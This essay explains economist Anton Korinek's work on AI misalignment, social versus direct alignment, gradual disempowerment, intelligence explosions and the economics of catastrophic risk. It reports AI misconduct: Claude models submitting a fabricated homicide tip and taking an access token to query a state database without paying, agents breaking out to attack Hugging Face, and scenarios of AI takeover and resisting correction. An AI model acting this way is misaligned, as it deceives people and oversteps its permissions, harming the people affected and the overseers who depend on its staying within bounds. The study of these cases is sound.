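# Anton Korinek on misalignment and catastrophic risk from advanced AI

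## Korinek's position on loss of control and catastrophe

Anton Korinek is an economist who studies how very capable AI could affect wages, growth and the distribution of income. He grew up in Austria, where he taught himself programming as a teenager, and received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2007. His early research was on financial crises. He turned to the economics of AI in 2015, when AI was improving quickly and his first child had just been born. He joined the University of Virginia in 2018 and later joined the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining its Economic Research team, on leave from the university, to lead work on how transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, could reshape economic activity.

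Korinek therefore works for a company whose risks he discusses. Most of the statements below predate the job: slides and an interview from 2018, an article from about 2019, an interview from September 2025 and a workshop lecture from December 2025. He also did the research for his paper on automating AI research while at Virginia. A university video and a paper with 21 co-authors came out after the move, both in September 2026. He already held the advisory seat when he gave the 2025 interview, so he had some tie to the company by then.

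An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones people intended. Korinek and his co-author Balwit distinguish alignment with the operator from alignment with society at large. Loss of control is a broader idea that covers people losing the ability to correct or stop AI systems, and also losing the ability to steer the institutions that rely on those systems. People could lose control of institutions even if the AI systems are obedient, if everyone who gives the orders has a reason to hand over more decisions.

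Korinek also uses two terms from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision causing it, such as smoke from a neighbor's bonfire. A public good is something everyone benefits from whether or not they paid, like a street lamp, so private sellers supply too little of it. AI safety involves both. A company that skimps on testing can release its model sooner while the public bears much of the risk, and research that makes every model safer also helps firms that paid nothing for it. In an undated interview for Harvard Business School, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The $100 Trillion Question*, Korinek warned of companies that cut corners and build ever riskier systems for fear of falling behind, though he did not think the systems of the day were particularly dangerous yet.

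### What he has said about catastrophe

His fullest general statement is in Sablik's interview *Anton Korinek* (2025), for the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Asked whether catastrophic outcomes concerned him, Korinek said he would not rule them out and that society should spend money to prevent them. He cited a rough calculation by the Stanford economist Chad Jones that would justify spending more than 1 percent of GDP a year. He wanted technical safety research, as well as governance that could handle an unprecedented concentration of power.

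Korinek described himself as an optimist by nature, but cautioned that people tend to carry their temperament into their analysis of AI. His best guess was that the leading labs are "not too wrong" about the dates they announce. Some experts at the time expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, within five years. When he spoke to Newman for *What if humans are no longer earth's most intelligent beings?* (2018), he had estimated that AGI was 15 to 50 years away.

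Korinek gave Sablik a practical reason for saying little about the worst cases. He will probably not have much impact on some existential risk scenarios, and he hopes that somebody is thinking about them, so he works on the ones where an economist can help. At the December 2025 workshop, he sorted his material into the good (growth), the bad (jobs and inequality) and the ugly (risks and alignment), and said he unfortunately did not have much to say about the ugly. He did call weighing disaster against benefit the main economic challenge in the debate. His reticence reflects his specialty and is not evidence that he thinks the danger is small.

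In the university video accompanying Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026), Korinek says AI could usher in a world close to utopian if it is well aligned with people. Otherwise, it could lead to "disastrous outcomes on a scale that is also difficult to imagine". He gave no odds for either outcome, and a search found no estimate from him of the probability of catastrophe. By contrast, the researchers in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the chance at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher.

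### An economy that does not need people

Korinek's own route to loss of control runs through markets and needs no machine revolt. By 2017 he was already describing people and AI as rivals in a race for scarce resources, and he laid out a model of their shared economy in a set of slides, Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), for a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research. Standard economics treats people as agents and machines as objects that people buy. Korinek described both in the same terms. Each absorbs resources to maintain itself and to multiply (people eat, machines draw electricity), each supplies labor, and each grows in number according to its own law. Output in the model is

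Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

where Lʰ and Lᵐ are human and machine labor, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivities, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. Everything the economy produces goes to one group or the other, so Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y.

The economy could still run with no people in it, provided that machine labor alone produced enough to keep the machines powered and in repair. The machines would provide demand as well as labor, because they would use the electricity, chips and buildings. They would not need to be conscious. Korinek adapted a phrase from Lincoln to describe this as an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines". He used the line again in the December 2025 lecture, adding that he did not think it was what people want.

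The main texts on how an economy without people would come about are a chapter that Korinek wrote with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz and *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a plain-language article from his university's Darden School of Business, undated but from about 2019. Korinek and Stiglitz note the fear that an AI might wipe out humanity because people stand in the way of its goals, but they set it aside. They assume that the social and economic system survives and ask what happens within it.

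First, machines learn to do more human work at lower cost, and competition pushes wages for that work down towards the cost of the machine. Wages may first rise, however. In one simulation by Korinek and Suh, they rise until about 80 percent of tasks are automated, because the remaining workers are scarce and well equipped, and then collapse. People as a whole do well early on, because machines make goods cheaply and compete mainly for materials like silicon that few people want for themselves.

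But machines improve and multiply far faster than people do. As their numbers grow, their demand for land and energy raises the prices of both, and people who live on falling wages can afford less and less. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this to the world of Thomas Malthus, in which population pressed against limited land until most people lived at subsistence. The human population could shrink without anyone starving, if the price of housing and education leads many people to have too few children to replace themselves. In another version in the chapter, wealthy people who enhance their own minds, rather than machines, leave everyone else behind.

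Korinek expects machines to gain control as well as resources. He told the Darden School of Business that "intelligence confers power", that people own and control everything because they have been the most intelligent beings around, and that machines will exert more of that power as they become more autonomous. He warned Newman that superintelligent systems might escape human control and pursue their own agenda, but added that even systems that respected human life would still use up land and energy and so impoverish people.

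The standard economic objection to the early part of this story is comparative advantage. An unproductive country still gains from trading with a productive one, so people should always have something worth selling to machines. Korinek replies in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI* that the theory implies both sides gain from trade, but not that the weaker side can live on the proceeds. That seems right, and it weakens the objection considerably once machines can do all human work. A better reason for caution is that most production involves physical work. In the lecture Korinek put purely cognitive work at 10 to 20 percent of the economy, so without capable and plentiful robots, most production would still depend on people even after AGI. He expects money to flow into robots if that happens, but building them takes time.

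### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this line of thought beyond the economy. They cite Korinek and Stiglitz for the claim that AI, unlike earlier machines, could replace human thinking in all areas, and they base a wage curve on simulations by Korinek and Suh. They first ask why economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well. Voting, strikes and consumer choice help, but they argue that the larger reason is that these systems cannot function without people. American consumers account for about 70 percent of GDP, and workers have received around 60 percent of it for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and staff. Even harmful ideologies were limited, because those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

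If AI takes over the work, institutions no longer depend on people and lose much of their reason to look after them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. This can happen without any individual AI system being misaligned or plotting.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy appears wealthy, because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Korinek's Malthusian race is a case of absolute disempowerment. He reasons mainly from prices and scarce resources, whereas Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on the weakening of institutions. They also present Korinek and Stiglitz as worried about power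 concentrating among a few people. That reading is partial, since the chapter also describes autonomous machines absorbing resources for themselves.

But people could still direct an economy that can run without them. Owners can decide what their machines produce, and voters can tax the proceeds and share them out. Korinek has long taken this possibility seriously. The 2018 slides list a guaranteed subsistence income, deliberate steering of technology, and a human "reservation" of property rights in scarce resources. He and Stiglitz even considered a ban on selling such rights to machines, reasoning that people would be tempted by the price.

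Kulveit and colleagues reply that each of these levers weakens as AI advances. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that hand decisions to AI, and AI labor may become too fast and too complex for any owner to supervise. Firms that grow rich on AI can spend money to shape policy and public opinion, while the government no longer needs its voters' work. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly concede in a footnote that people can enforce ownership over machines while they can still threaten to switch them off, but that if the gap in intelligence grows too wide, people will be in the position of a two-year-old asserting property rights against adults.

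The reply establishes that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control, but not that owners and voters must lose. Governments enter this period with their powers intact and their citizens' labor still valuable, and they could secure people's claims before either changes. No growth model can predict whether they would, because that depends on politics. *Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI progress continues throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds the same assumption in all accounts of this kind. The assumption would fail if mass unemployment led voters to stop the building of data centers.

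### Automating AI research

How long owners and voters would have depends on how fast AI improves. Korinek's main work on that is a paper with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). The simplest form of the question, which the four economists take from earlier work, has a machine whose capability A feeds its own improvement:

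dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

If φ is negative, each advance is harder to achieve than the last and the growth rate falls towards zero. If φ is zero, growth is exponential. If φ is positive, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which economists call a singularity.

Davidson and colleagues replace the single number φ with a network of sectors that improve one another. In a technological feedback loop, AI does research that improves software and chips, which in turn make AI a better and more plentiful researcher. In an economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

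In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four authors explain that whether growth becomes explosive depends on labor's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI performs. If automation is spread evenly across sectors, automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent would double the growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods.

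Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the 13 percent rests on a generous assumption that slow human tasks never delay the fast automated ones. They show that sufficiently rapid automation of further tasks can offset such bottlenecks, but that an economy just over the threshold might take decades to explode. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises a separate difficulty, which is that a true singularity requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. This is a serious obstacle because training runs for the largest models can take three months or more.

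Korinek told Cole that full automation of AI research could bring a singularity "within as little as three years". The paper's abstract and the column both give six years, for a case that also includes a small amount of automation in the rest of the economy. The six-year figure is the better one to cite, though it comes from a calculation described in the column as back-of-the-envelope.

The result is about growth, not risk. None of the three quantities measures whether AI does what people want, so the model would produce the same curve for a benign system as for a misaligned one. Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a later paper, makes the connection to loss of control. It lists Korinek under both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. He wrote it with 21 others, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its wording cannot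 count as his own.

Chan and colleagues argue that as people drop out of AI research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to catch faults, so misaligned systems could corrupt the development of their successors or escape containment. They cite an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, running separate security tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More capable systems might persist outside their operators' reach, and in the extreme case humanity could be marginalized or go extinct. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that AI may become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally, and that it could speed up safety research, either of which would give society more room to respond.

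## The 2022 paper on direct and social alignment

Korinek's main work on misalignment itself is *Aligned with Whom?*, which dates from May 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT. He wrote it with Avital Balwit, then at Oxford, for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Korinek and Balwit (2022) object that writers on AI alignment often say AI should pursue "our" goals without saying who "we" are.

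Korinek and Avital Balwit call whoever creates, runs and controls an AI system its operator. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Many well-known definitions of alignment cover only one of these or don't specify which they mean. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants, but the operator may want something that harms other people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of machines whose objectives differ from "our own", which could mean the operator's or humanity's.

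### How direct alignment fails

Korinek and Balwit borrow their framework from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee. In the classic problem, the two want different things and the employer can't see everything the employee does, so economists study how pay and penalties can align their interests. With AI, the principal can try to build the right goals into the agent from the start. People delegate to agents who know more or have more time, so both human and AI agents need some freedom to be useful, but that freedom also lets them do harm if their goals differ from the principal's.

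Direct alignment can fail at any of three steps. The operator must first work out what goal to set. People balance many aims without noticing, so they can name one and forget the rest. In one of the paper's examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarization. Next, the operator must convey the goal to the system. Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother Jonathan, but the phone calls and wakes his boss instead. Finally, the system must turn the goal into the right actions. Ted wants a résumé screener free of racial bias and removes race from the training data, but the system infers race from names, addresses and schools and still makes biased choices.

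Tim's example is now dated, because Korinek and Balwit thought that AI systems would probably be unable to resolve ambiguities through common sense, and today's language models do so routinely. The models still fail when an instruction has a gap that its writer did not notice.

The remedies for all three failures are mainly technical. For example, developers can test a system in conditions unlike those of its training, or have it infer a person's goals from their behavior. Operators have good reason to pay for this work because they are the ones who don't get what they wanted when a system fails.

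### How social alignment fails

In the paper's other version of the Mark example, he learns that his model is polarizing people and leaves it running. The software and its effects are the same, but the system now does what its operator wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. Classifying a failure therefore requires knowing what the operator wanted as well as how the system behaved.

Korinek (2026), *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, a set of slides for a meeting of the American Economic Association, lists a biased screening algorithm as directly aligned but socially misaligned, although Ted's screener was a failure of direct alignment. The two classifications are consistent because the algorithm on the slide only had to screen efficiently, whereas Ted also wanted fairness. The slides summarize the remedies as "better engineering" for direct alignment and "better institutions"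 for social alignment.

Better engineering would not help with the second Mark, because his model already works. The polarization is an externality, so he has little reason to consider it. Korinek and Balwit also cite surveillance, consumer manipulation and automation that lowers wages. Externalities can also be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits society far more than its developer. Social alignment does not require eliminating every harm. A system that creates great value but displaces some jobs may be worth having if society would choose that tradeoff.

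To work out what society would choose, Korinek and Balwit begin with an ideal case in which society has a complete ranking of the options and runs the AI system itself. Social alignment would then be direct alignment with society as the operator. Economists often express such a ranking as a social welfare function, which gives every option a score. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, while a Rawlsian one counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. AI developers may find welfare functions appealing because they already train systems to maximize a number, but Korinek and Balwit warn that a bad welfare function does harm even if the people who impose it mean well. A perfectly altruistic operator runs a similar risk, and becomes a dictator once his idea of what society wants differs from what it actually wants.

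Real societies have no complete ranking of options, but they do agree on some comparisons, and the paper's working definition of social alignment is based on those. Suppose that nearly everyone prefers A to B and A to C, but people can't agree on whether B is better than C. A socially aligned system never picks B or C when A is available, but society's preferences don't determine how it should choose between B and C.

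Larger groups usually agree on less, so a company's staff may share many aims that the country as a whole does not. When two companies compete, each company's AI system can harm the other company by winning its customers. Both systems may still be socially aligned at the national level because the country's norms permit competition.

### Existing norms and new ones

Much of the governance Korinek and Balwit want would enforce norms society already has. Customs and laws bind the people and companies that operate AI, and so constrain their systems too. For instance, because civilians may not kill, they may not program robots to kill. Governments could require impact assessments like those for highways and pipelines, ban the most harmful uses and set minimum safety standards. They could also tax activities that do some good but too much harm when unchecked, such as tracking individuals. Informal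 pressure matters too, including what AI developers consider ethical to build.

Old norms are not enough when AI makes practical something that used to be impractical. Surveillance once took so much labor that governments reserved it for high-value targets, so a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. Such a law is necessary now that AI can do that labor.

Korinek and Balwit also want norms that apply directly to AI systems. Regulating operators would be enough if operators always respected social norms and their systems always did what they intended, but neither is reliably true. A rule that lending systems must be unbiased restrains a company that cares only about profit and helps a well-meaning but inexperienced entrepreneur. It may be easier to enforce than the old rules, since an algorithm is easier to check for bias than the separate decisions of many loan officers.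 In a 2021 essay about Facebook, Korinek had already proposed a public body to pursue such aims.

Korinek and Avital Balwit say little about existential risk in the paper. They mention human extinction once, as something almost everyone agrees should be avoided, and say once that misalignment could be catastrophic. They add that most people would probably also object to a superhuman AI that displaced all human labor and left people without the means to survive, which is the danger Korinek describes in his work on machines and scarce resources. They argue that misalignment becomes more dangerous as people delegate to AI more often, for higher stakes and with less oversight. They also ask how society will align far more powerful systems if it already struggles to align the ones it has. This worry is reasonable, but it extrapolates from hiring software and social networks, and the paper doesn't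 explain how a system might resist correction.

### When obedience makes things worse

An AI system can be aligned in both senses, in one or in neither. Most of the examples in the table below come from Korinek and Balwit, though they do not tabulate the combinations themselves. The third row adapts their case of a corporation that pursues profit blindly.

| Does what its operator wants? | Serves society's goals? | Example |
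|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A scientific tool that works as intended and benefits people far beyond its developer |
| Yes | No | Mark's recommendation model, after he learns of the polarization and leaves it running |
| No | Yes | A lending system that treats applicants fairly because the law requires it, though the bank would rather discriminate |
| No | No | Ted's résumé screener, which discriminates against his wishes and society's |

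The lending system shows that direct alignment is not always desirable, and Mark's model shows why a perfectly obedient system can be more dangerous to others than a faulty one. Ted will try to repair his screener once he discovers the bias, but an operator who is getting what he wants has no reason to change the system, and any improvement in the engineering makes it better at the harmful task. Obedience also removes a check that human staff provide. A government that wants to spy on its critics needs many officers, some of whom may refuse or talk to the press, whereas obedient machines would carry out the orders.

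But an obedient system is safer than a disobedient one if its operator is decent, and even a bad operator can be taken to court. If a very capable system stopped obeying anybody, a court would have no one it could order to switch it off. This is closer to what most people mean by loss of control, and institutions for governing operators would do little about it.

### Claude and the Philadelphia police

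A case from October 2026 illustrates the distinction, though Korinek did not apply it to this case himself, and he now works for Anthropic, the company involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several occasions on which Claude models took actions they should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

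In the best-known incident, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. On July 18, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area and submitted the form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The page contained no description of a perpetrator. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

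Apparently nobody wanted this. Anthropic says Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. The incident burdened the police, and could have burdened investigators and a grieving family if someone had followed up the tip. It was a direct failure, because Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. In this respect it resembles Tim's phone call, with more at stake. It was also a social failure, since almost everyone agrees that people should not send the police invented evidence, which puts it in the same category as Ted's screener.

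A second incident is harder to classify as a direct or social failure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was working on a statistics project for an Anthropic researcher when it took an access token from a public dashboard run by a state agency. With that token, it searched the agency's database without paying the fee. This helped the researcher's project at the agency's expense. If the researcher hadn't cared how the model got the data, it would have been a purely social failure. Anthropic regards the action as unintended, so it was also a direct failure, but operators have less reason to look for this kind because they get what they asked for. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence", which means working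 around a restriction when the task can't otherwise be completed.

Korinek and Balwit had warned that operators may be unaware of the harm their systems do and may lack the incentive to find out. Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic's response was largely technical. It cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and began to modify its training. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, wanted independent third-party verification. That would be an institutional remedy, and it would address the delay more directly than better training would.

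### Is it just regulation, and whose goals count?

Social alignment can look like ordinary regulation under a new name. A polluting factory also serves its owner at the public's expense, but it isn't usually called misaligned. The remedies are familiar too. Korinek and Balwit call taxes and subsidies a "classic fix" for externalities, and they take impact assessments from environmental policy.

The best reply is that AI systems, unlike factories, increasingly make decisions that used to belong to people. When a system acts without anyone reviewing the action, society needs norms for the system's behavior as well as its operator's. This reply is only partly convincing, because nobody can fine a model, so any norm for AI must in practice bind a company. The policy tools for that are mostly old ones, since product safety law already limits what manufacturers' products may do. The term "social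 alignment" is more useful as a correction to AI researchers, who might otherwise consider alignment solved once systems did as they were told.

A deeper objection is that society has no single set of goals to align with. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post, makes the point simply: people are not aligned with one another, so an AI system can hardly be aligned with humans in general. There is also a mathematical version, which Korinek and Balwit acknowledge. Suppose three voters rank three options as follows:

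- Voter 1: A > B > C
- Voter 2: B > C > A
- Voter 3: C > A > B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under a few modest conditions, no method of combining individual rankings avoids such problems in general unless it lets one person dictate the result.

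Korinek and Balwit answer with their partial ranking. People who disagree about a great deal can still agree that AI should save lives and not actively discriminate against minorities, and rights can protect these points of agreement while leaving the rest open. This is enough to condemn the Philadelphia tip, but it helps much less in deciding how many jobs to give up for faster growth or who should own the machines. Korinek's other work makes these questions urgent, but he and Balwit leave them to governance.

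Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that an AI system serving many people should maximize the satisfaction of their combined preferences. They think preferences fail to capture much of what people value, so even a perfect method of combining them would give the system the wrong goal. Instead, they want AI systems to follow normative standards suited to their social roles. A medical assistant, for example, might follow the standards of good medical advice.

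The partial ranking does not fully meet this objection, because it too consists of preferences. In practice, though, the two positions are fairly close. Korinek and Balwit warn that welfare functions can overlook moral duties that hold regardless of consequences, and they rely heavily on rights and norms. Role-based standards also share the original difficulty, since somebody has to decide what each role requires. In a later paper, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turn to contractualism, the view that a choice should be judged by whether the people it affects could agree to it.

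Korinek has kept to the distinction. When Sablik asked him about catastrophic outcomes in September 2025, he said that AI must be aligned with human values and the goals of society, "not just individual or corporate objectives". In 2022 he and Balwit had illustrated social misalignment mostly with bias, polarization and surveillance, but by 2025 he was presenting social alignment as one of the things needed to prevent a catastrophe.

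## Weighing the cost of disaster against the benefits of AI

At the end of his December 2025 workshop lecture, Korinek described the main economic challenge in the debate over AI risk as a tradeoff between the expected costs of disaster and the expected benefits of AI. He admitted that this was a cold-blooded way to put it. An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a likely gain.

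The tradeoff is not only between lives and wealth, because AI could kill everyone but could also let people live for hundreds of years. Korinek objected mainly that a handful of executives at a few powerful organizations now make this choice for all of humanity. They keep a huge amount of the gains if they succeed, but everyone suffers if they fail. He called this a classic externality and said he didn't think it was good. He also noted that people dislike great uncertainty, great inequality and very rapid change, and he counts these preferences among the human values that AI should be aligned with.

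### A launch decision in numbers

Korinek gave no formula, but a simple model shows how far a developer's interests can diverge from society's. The model and its numbers are illustrative and not his. Suppose a company can launch an AI system that brings society a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in disaster, which has probability p. Society gains on average if

(1 − p)B > pL

With B = 100 and L = 2,000, society should accept a risk of up to 100/2,100, or about 4.8 percent.

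The company captures only a share s of the benefit and bears only a share c of the loss. It gains from launching if

(1 − p)sB > pcL

If s is 10 percent and c is 1 percent, the company weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 20, so it will launch at any risk up to 10/30, or about 33 percent. At any risk between 4.8 and 33 percent, the launch is good for the company but bad for society.

The gap arises because the company's share of the loss is smaller than its share of the benefit. If both shares were 10 percent, the company would stop at 4.8 percent, as society would. In practice the company's share of the loss, c, is likely to be small, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Its executives would also die in an extinction, but a selfish executive counts only their own life out of eight billion. Competition between developers adds to the pressure to proceed, since a company that holds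 back may lose the benefit to a rival.

### Safety research as a public good

The same example shows why companies spend too little on safety. Suppose a research project would make disaster one percentage point less likely. The project is worth 21 to society (1 percent of B + L) but only 0.3 to the company (1 percent of sB + cL). The company would therefore turn it down if it cost 1, even though society would gain 20.

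Safety research also has the features of a public good. If one lab publishes a way to detect deception in AI models, its rivals can use it for free, so each company and each country has a reason to wait for others to pay for the research. In his interview with Sablik, Korinek wanted society to spend more on safety research, but he did not call it a public good there or in the lecture.

The description doesn't fit all safety work. Companies have good reason to fund research on making models reliably do what users ask themselves, because such models are easier to sell. They have much less reason to fund research that mainly protects people who aren't their customers, which is closer to what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment.

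### How much to spend

The estimate Korinek cited to Sablik, more than 1 percent of GDP a year, comes from Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones starts by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States accepted a loss of about 4 percent of GDP to protect people from a 0.3 percent risk of death. Many experts estimate that advanced AI poses at least as great a risk of catastrophe over the next decade.

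He then uses the value of a statistical life, which American policymakers put at around $10 million. This is not the price of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. For a 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone, the calculation is

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

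which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, it comes to about 5 percent of GDP annually.

That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones therefore builds a model in which a one-time risk of extinction falls as spending rises, and he runs simulations in which both the risk and the effectiveness of spending are uncertain. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

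The results vary widely with the assumptions. In *preventing the terminator scenario*, a blog post about the paper, Klement starts from a case in which the best level of spending is about four times the US defense budget. Halving the risk lowers that level to 8.3 percent of GDP. It is 5.9 percent if spending removes only a fifth of the risk rather than half, and 29.5 percent if future generations count.

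Even the low end, one percent of US GDP, is about $290 billion a year, according to the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude). For comparison, the Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects all AI investment in the United States to reach 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026. Safety researchers probably couldn't use $290 billion a year well straight away, which is a reason to increase spending gradually but doesn't justify keeping it near today's level.

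### Whether to build it at all

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones had earlier asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The launch model above treats every unit of benefit as equally valuable, but people usually value extra money less as they get richer. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, here γ, measures how quickly that value declines. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

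In Jones's calibration, a year of life today is worth about six times a year's consumption. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary of the paper for non-economists, explains that this value always stays below 7 if γ is 2, and below 6.5 if γ is 3. With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth tomorrow would raise the value of a year from 6 to at most 7, which would justify a risk of death of no more than one in seven. Growth takes time, and people would get richer without AI, so the acceptable risk is much lower. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) puts it at 33 percent if γ is 1 but at 2 percent or less if γ is 2 or 3.

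He also wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk averse than other people. If so, the executives in Korinek's complaint have two reasons to accept too much risk. They bear a small share of the loss, and they are less worried about risk than the people on whose behalf they take it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) take the question further in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asking what a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would do about transformative AI. They define this strictly, as AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. Korinek is not an author, but he is among the economists they thank for comments.

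In their model, an AI takeover is the source of both the extra growth and the danger. As long as people make the important decisions, they slow the economy down, and it grows at 1.75 percent a year. Once AI makes those decisions, growth could rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. But people could not take control back. The AI might be misaligned from the start, or it might begin with good goals and resist correction when they later turn out to be flawed. Growiec and Prettner write the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment as

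p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned at that point, and p₄ that an initially aligned AI cannot be corrected. If all four are 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent.

Growiec and Prettner try values of risk aversion from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, in line with most estimates of how people behave. With these values, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and, if the risk can't be eliminated, may prefer not to develop transformative AI. The gains from growth can outweigh extinction only if well-being has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay a great deal for safety.

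The choice is this stark partly because growth explodes in the model only with a takeover. The growth model that Korinek built with Davidson and colleagues doesn't require one. Under its generous assumptions, automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for explosive growth, which would leave plenty of decisions to people. If society could get much of the growth while keeping control, the planner would have a better option than gambling or giving up the technology.

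### Where other economists stand

There is little direct evidence of what economists in general think about this tradeoff. The Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls more than 40 finance professors. Its September 2026 column on AI risk opened with Anthropic employees' fears of human extinction, but the accompanying poll was about financial markets. The first question, as listed on its *Finance Panel* page, was whether the AI boom "has substantially increased" how exposed the economy and stock market are to "a single concentrated source of tail risk". The second was whether financing from suppliers such as Nvidia substantially adds to the boom's financial risks.

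Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) printed three answers to each question. On the first, Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agreed, citing AI companies' growing debts and their weight in stock indices. Steve Kaplan of Chicago also agreed but thought the expected benefits made the bet "extremely favorable". John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed because he considers wars and financial crises more dangerous than trouble in one industry. On the second question, one respondent agreed, one disagreed and one was uncertain.

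Kaplan's reasoning has the same form as Korinek's tradeoff, but people can recover from a stock market crash. The poll therefore doesn't measure how economists would weigh a permanent loss.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists themselves raised existential risk as one of the extreme outcomes that could affect growth if AI advances rapidly. Gans discusses Jones's calculation in *i think we will be ok*.

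A survey of national security experts comes closer to Korinek's question. Most participants put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate to pursue global AI leadership, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

### Objections to the method

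The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of p(doom) that range from below 0.01 percent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 50 percent, and a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, puts it at 0.38 percent. There is no past event to check any of these estimates against.

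But the case for spending heavily on safety holds across a wide range of guesses. On Jones's arithmetic, removing even the 0.38 percent risk that superforecasters estimate would be worth $38,000 per American, or around half a percent of GDP a year over the rest of the century. Only estimates as low as LeCun's are too low to justify large spending. The launch decision is much more sensitive to the estimate. The 4.8 percent cutoff in the example falls in the middle of the experts' estimates, so some of them would launch and others would not. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore a better guide to how much to spend on safety than to whether to launch.

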